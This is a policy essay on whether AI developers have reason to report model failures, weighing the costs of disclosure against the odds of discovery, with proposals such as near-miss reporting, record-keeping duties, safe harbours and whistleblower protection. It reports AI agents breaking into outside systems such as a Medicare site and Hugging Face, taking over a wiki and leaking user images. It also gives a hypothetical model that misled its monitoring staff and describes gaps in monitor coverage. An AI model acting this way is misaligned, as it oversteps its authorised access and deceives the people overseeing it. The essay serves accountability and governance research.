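The Medicare breach drew a stronger political reaction than its direct harm would suggest. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, not patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. The breach still led to a call between the prime minister and OpenAI's chief executive, a parliamentary hearing and plans for a new regulator.

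The delay was only one reason for all of this. The victim was also a government, which, unlike Hugging Face, can hold hearings and write laws. Marles objected mainly to the failure itself, saying that the agent had done something nobody asked it to do and calling the incident a warning about technology developed without safeguards. Australia's planned rules address both the delay and the failure. Developers will have to report incidents quickly and publish their safety plans, as well as build security into their models, manage serious risks and let outsiders test their systems.

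The Philadelphia case gives clearer evidence that delay can anger people by itself, because the false tip had been filtered out as spam. But the police may have objected to how long Anthropic took to notice as well as how long it took to tell them.

In the EU, OpenAI faces a possible formal investigation over the Hugging Face break-in, which it reported. It did not formally report RubyGems, and the known consequence is that the AI Office contacted the company. The difference may not be due to disclosure, because Hugging Face was the more serious incident and would probably have drawn more attention however it came out. The selection bias here is the opposite of the one in famous corporate scandals, because the worst known failure was among the most fully disclosed, which makes honesty appear to lead to harsher consequences.

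Google's case does not show whether the quietest company fared best. Press reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the Commission's requests, but Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so Google may have received one too.

The Medicare breach comes closest to showing what a developer risks by reporting a failure that nobody else has noticed. Australia's security agencies had not detected the agent in the 83 days before OpenAI's email, and Albanese asked the inquiry to find out why. If OpenAI had said nothing, the breach might have stayed secret, and the company might have avoided the hearing and the apology. But a leak, a lawsuit or researchers like those who exposed RubyGems might also have revealed it later, and OpenAI would then have had to explain why it had deliberately stayed silent instead of explaining a month's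 delay.

Cruise's heaviest loss came when California suspended its permit and took its cars off the road. The three state AI laws have no close equivalent, because none requires a permit to train or test a model. The most similar penalty is in the EU, where the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost a large developer far more than a fine.

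## Do AI developers have good reason to report model failures honestly?

A developer that finds a failure no one else can see faces the same choice Tarn Boilers faced in January, whether to report it or hide it. It can expect to lose less by reporting if the loss from reporting is smaller than the loss from being found out multiplied by the probability of being found out.

Shortly before a release, Merrow, a hypothetical AI developer, finds in its training logs that the new model misled the staff monitoring it. The failure affected nobody outside the company, and Merrow can correct it within a week whether or not it tells anyone. Its lawyers think the failure is just serious enough for California's law to require a report.

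All of Merrow's figures are invented too. If Merrow reports the failure, regulators and large customers will want new tests, which will delay the release by two months and cost $120 million in sales. Some customers will leave anyway, at a cost of $50 million, and lawyers and outside testers will charge $30 million. Reporting therefore costs $200 million.

If Merrow stays silent and the truth comes out a year later, it will lose $800 million: $400 million of business from customers who feel deceived, $150 million while the model is off the market, $150 million in payments to investors, $99 million in payments to lawyers and testers, and a $1 million fine.

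Reporting costs Merrow $200 million and being caught hiding the failure costs $800 million, so the two choices cost the same on average if the chance of discovery is 25%. If the chance is one in three, which was Dyck and colleagues' best estimate for corporate fraud, hiding costs $267 million on average and Merrow should report. If the chance is one in ten, hiding costs $80 million on average, which is less than reporting.

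The fine makes almost no difference. Without it, the break-even probability would rise from 25% to 25.03%.

| Consequences if the truth comes out | Total cost | Reporting is cheaper if the detection probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | $800m | 25% |
| All except lost customers | $400m | 50% |
| All except lost customers and the payment to investors | $250m | 80% |
| Only the $1m fine | $1m | Never, even if discovery is certain |

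California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, about what OpenAI spends every two days reviewing its agents' past activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). If a hidden failure had a one-in-three chance of being discovered, the fine could give a developer reason to report it only if reporting cost less than about $333,000.

Merrow's reason to report honestly must therefore come from the other losses, and none of them is dependable. The studies of share prices suggest that companies lose trust when they deceive customers or investors, but lose hardly any when they harm strangers. A business that builds its products on Merrow's model might well feel deceived, but someone whose web server was broken into by Merrow's agents is a stranger. Investors can sue only if Merrow told them something misleading, so Merrow can reduce that risk by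 saying little about safety. Unlike Cruise, Merrow has no state permit to lose, although the European Commission could take its model off the market.

### What makes AI failures easier or harder to hide

Merrow's failure left no victim, so silence is much safer for Merrow than it was for Tarn. A cracked valve eventually hurts someone, who sues. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a paper from January 2026, points out that companies can use their most capable models internally, for example to speed up AI research, where outsiders can't scrutinise what happens. The paper also argues that current rules cover this use incompletely, partly because the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear.

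Outsiders discover most of the AI failures that become public. Of the 480 incidents in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), internal monitoring detected only 24. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. The database probably leaves out many failures that companies found and fixed quietly, such as Merrow's, so the share that companies find themselves is likely higher than 5%.

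When an agent enters another organisation's system, that organisation may have its own records of the visit, which makes it riskier for the developer to stay silent. In September 2026, researchers used the edit history of a dormant German wiki to rebuild pages that OpenAI's agents had written, and found roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

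But the victim of an intrusion may not know whose agent was responsible, or may not notice the intrusion at all, as Australia's security agencies did not. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations, including a more reliable way to trace agents to their developers.

Logs can encourage or discourage honest reporting. A developer's computers can record almost everything a model does, so proof of a hidden failure may survive for years, but perhaps nobody will read it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes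 of data (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*). A developer cannot knowingly conceal a failure in logs it has never read, but a court may later order it to hand them over, and a developer that fears this can keep fewer logs.

One discovery can also lead to others. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff found evidence of more incidents while investigating the Hugging Face break-in. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, Google and Meta searched their own records and found similar behaviour.

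This raises the risk for a developer that hides several failures. If Merrow hides ten, each with a 5% chance of coming out by itself, and the exposure of any one would lead investigators to the other nine, then each has about a 40% chance of coming out. Merrow may miss this if it considers each failure separately, and think the chance is safely below the 25% break-even point.

Employees can also reveal a failure. Seetharaman and colleagues report that about 100 people took part in some way in OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. If each of 100 people independently had a 1% chance of revealing a secret within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. With ten people it is about 10%, so a developer that wants to hide something has good reason to tell fewer people. Two people familiar with OpenAI's inquiry described it as locked down and shaped by its lawyers.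 Reuters had earlier reported that the lawyers discouraged investigators from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denies. These people still talked to reporters, which shows how hard it is to keep such an inquiry secret.

Competition adds to the disadvantages of reporting a failure, because a candid report gives rivals something to show customers and tells them what to fix in their own systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks that every company wants reported, or when combined with safe harbours. It also suggests letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers, although there are so few leading developers that rivals could often guess which company was involved. Reporting first is less of a disadvantage if rivals turn out to have the same problem, as several did in 2026.

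Vague thresholds make it easier to stay silent, because a developer can decide in good faith that a failure was not serious enough to report. OpenAI has promised to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", but no law requires it to. Even the number of incidents can be unclear. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. If the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, hiding a failure that happened 500 times could cost a developer $1 million or $500 million, depending on the answer.

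A developer can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns. Suppose a hidden fault has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but a developer worth $500 billion has an expected loss of at most $5 billion, so it bears at most a twentieth of the risk. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody would be left to impose or collect a fine. The developer's managers would suffer too, which gives them a reason to fix the fault, but not necessarily to report it. For the worst failures, penalties can work only if they apply to hiding warning signs, before a catastrophe happens.

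### Do candid developers get the blame?

A manager at Merrow could object that the developers that disclosed the most in 2026 also attracted the most criticism. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used OpenAI's own technical report on the break-in to show that the company had failed to act on several warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. That month, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that facts already in the public record suggested it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. The European Commission first used its new powers to question two companies that had disclosed their incidents, as described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

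OpenAI could not have avoided all of this by staying silent. Hugging Face was a witness, and GovAI points out that some of the public information about recent incidents came from companies that agents had breached. But OpenAI might have kept the missed alert of 27 June secret for longer, so disclosing it probably did leave the company worse off.

Developers have also drawn criticism for staying silent, and OpenAI seems to have responded to it. On 29 September, a few days after Australia's prime minister complained about the late report of the Medicare breach, the company found that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government site. This time it told the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny. One quick report at the height of a scandal doesn't show that OpenAI will keep reporting quickly.

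None of this would persuade Merrow, because nobody outside the company saw its failure. If regulators question only the developers that report, Merrow is safer saying nothing. One possible remedy, drawn from Kaplow and Shavell's model, is to keep inspecting firms that report nothing. After one developer reports a new kind of failure, a regulator could ask every large developer whether and how it has looked for the same failure.

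Regulators could also publish how much activity each developer monitored. A developer that finds 20 failures in a million monitored runs may be safer than one that finds two in a thousand, but the first developer looks ten times worse if the public sees only the number of failures. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly argue that a good reporting system would count the cases that developers contained as well as the ones they did not.

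### Reporting near misses

GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. Under such a rule, Merrow's lawyers could not argue that a failure without a victim falls below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, also covers some failures that cause no harm and has sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

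The main difficulty is the number of reports. Danish air traffic controllers filed far more reports once the law required and protected reporting, and AI agents take many more actions than controllers do. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider reporting may burden companies and authorities, particularly if someone has to read each report. Developers might also send in hundreds of trivial reports and leave out an important one, like the polluters that confessed mostly to paperwork violations.

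Regulators could ask for full reports only on certain kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving monitors or entering an outside system, and for monthly totals of everything else. The totals would still help them notice problems that look minor individually. But a duty to report near misses doesn't make hidden ones easier to find. Merrow would still save money by breaking the rule if the fine were only $1 million.

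### Records and outside investigators

GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Google could never establish whether anyone had misused the Google+ bug because the logs were missing. A duty to keep records would make failing to keep such logs an offence, so firms could not escape penalties for concealment as easily by recording less.

However, logs can contain users' private information, so the more of them a developer stores, the more it can leak. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details even after a company has disguised them. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which the agents could access because the company trains its models partly on users' data.

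The law could limit this risk by covering what agents do, such as the sites they visit and the files they open, rather than every conversation, and by letting developers delete the records after a few years. Investigators would lose some context. Developers would also have to read a sample of the records, because unread logs help only after an accident. OpenAI's review costs at least $15 million a month, but part of that presumably comes from working through a backlog.

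Preserved records are more useful if someone other than the developer can examine them. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that the organisation running an agent also controls the record of what it did, the labels and the timing of disclosure. GovAI therefore recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a similar proposal from METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth.

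Outside investigators make it harder to get away with a half-true report, but they may discourage a developer from reporting at all. If an investigation adds $50 million to Merrow's costs whether Merrow reports or the truth comes out some other way, the break-even probability rises from 25% to 29%. American aviation reduces this problem by separating investigation from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, cannot fine anyone, and courts may not use its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages. AI developers might accept investigators more readily on similar terms.

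Investigations also have to lead to repairs, and airlines' reports to the FAA did not always lead to any. GovAI would require developers to plan how to fix failures, and have someone check that they carried out those plans.

### Safe harbours

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour that works much like the EPA's Audit Policy and also excludes some cases of bad faith. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours for AI developers.

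Under current state fines, a safe harbour that covered only the fine would save Merrow at most $1 million, while reporting would cost it $200 million. To affect the decision, the safe harbour would have to reduce a larger cost, such as the risk that plaintiffs or other agencies will use the report against the developer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, recommends protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

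A broad safe harbour for developers that report failures could take away victims' right to compensation. A developer that expects forgiveness may also take less care, as Admati and colleagues warn and Southwest Airlines' repeated reports suggest. A narrower safe harbour could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to prove their case in other ways. It could also exclude repeat violations and take back whatever the developer saved by breaking the rules, as the EPA's policy does. Nobody knows how much protection it would take to make AI developers report, so it makes sense to begin with a pilot.

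IAPS also suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. If Merrow would forfeit a $200 million bond for hiding its failure, discovery would cost it $1 billion and the break-even probability would fall from 25% to 20%. A bond could still penalize a developer that later went bankrupt, because someone else would already hold the money. But a developer that expected to hide failures would probably not join a voluntary scheme, so the bond would have to be compulsory to reach such developers.

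### Whistleblowers and larger fines

Protecting whistleblowers makes hidden failures more likely to be detected. If better protection raised Merrow's chance of being caught from 15% to 30%, reporting would cost it less than hiding the failure, even if penalties stayed the same. However, employees who know about a failure may still stay silent because they own shares in the company or hope to work for one of its few rivals, and California's law does not protect all of them. Developers can also respond by letting fewer people know about failures.

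Lawmakers could extend protection to every employee and contractor who reports a serious danger. To keep a failure secret, a developer would then have to hide it from most of its staff, which would make it harder to fix. Lawmakers could also pay whistleblowers for information. The SEC gives them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. But 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which is not much for someone risking a career in AI, so fines would need to be larger to fund adequate rewards.

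The EU already scales its fines to revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million. If that were the only penalty, reporting a failure would cost Merrow less than hiding it as long as the chance of detection was above 67%. With $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, and that threshold would fall to 22%.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger because a new developer can train a powerful model before it has many customers. Regulators also tend to set fines well below the maximum. The European Commission's fine for Facebook over WhatsApp, for example, was less than half of what the law allowed. Sanchirico's work also implies that if lawmakers raise fines for the failure itself, they increase the reward for destroying the evidence.

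Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by reserving the largest fines for concealment and increasing them with each month of silence. A developer that reported promptly would then not face the higher maximum. For developers with little revenue, the fine could depend on what they spent on training their models, since a developer that can afford to train a frontier model has money even if it has no customers yet.
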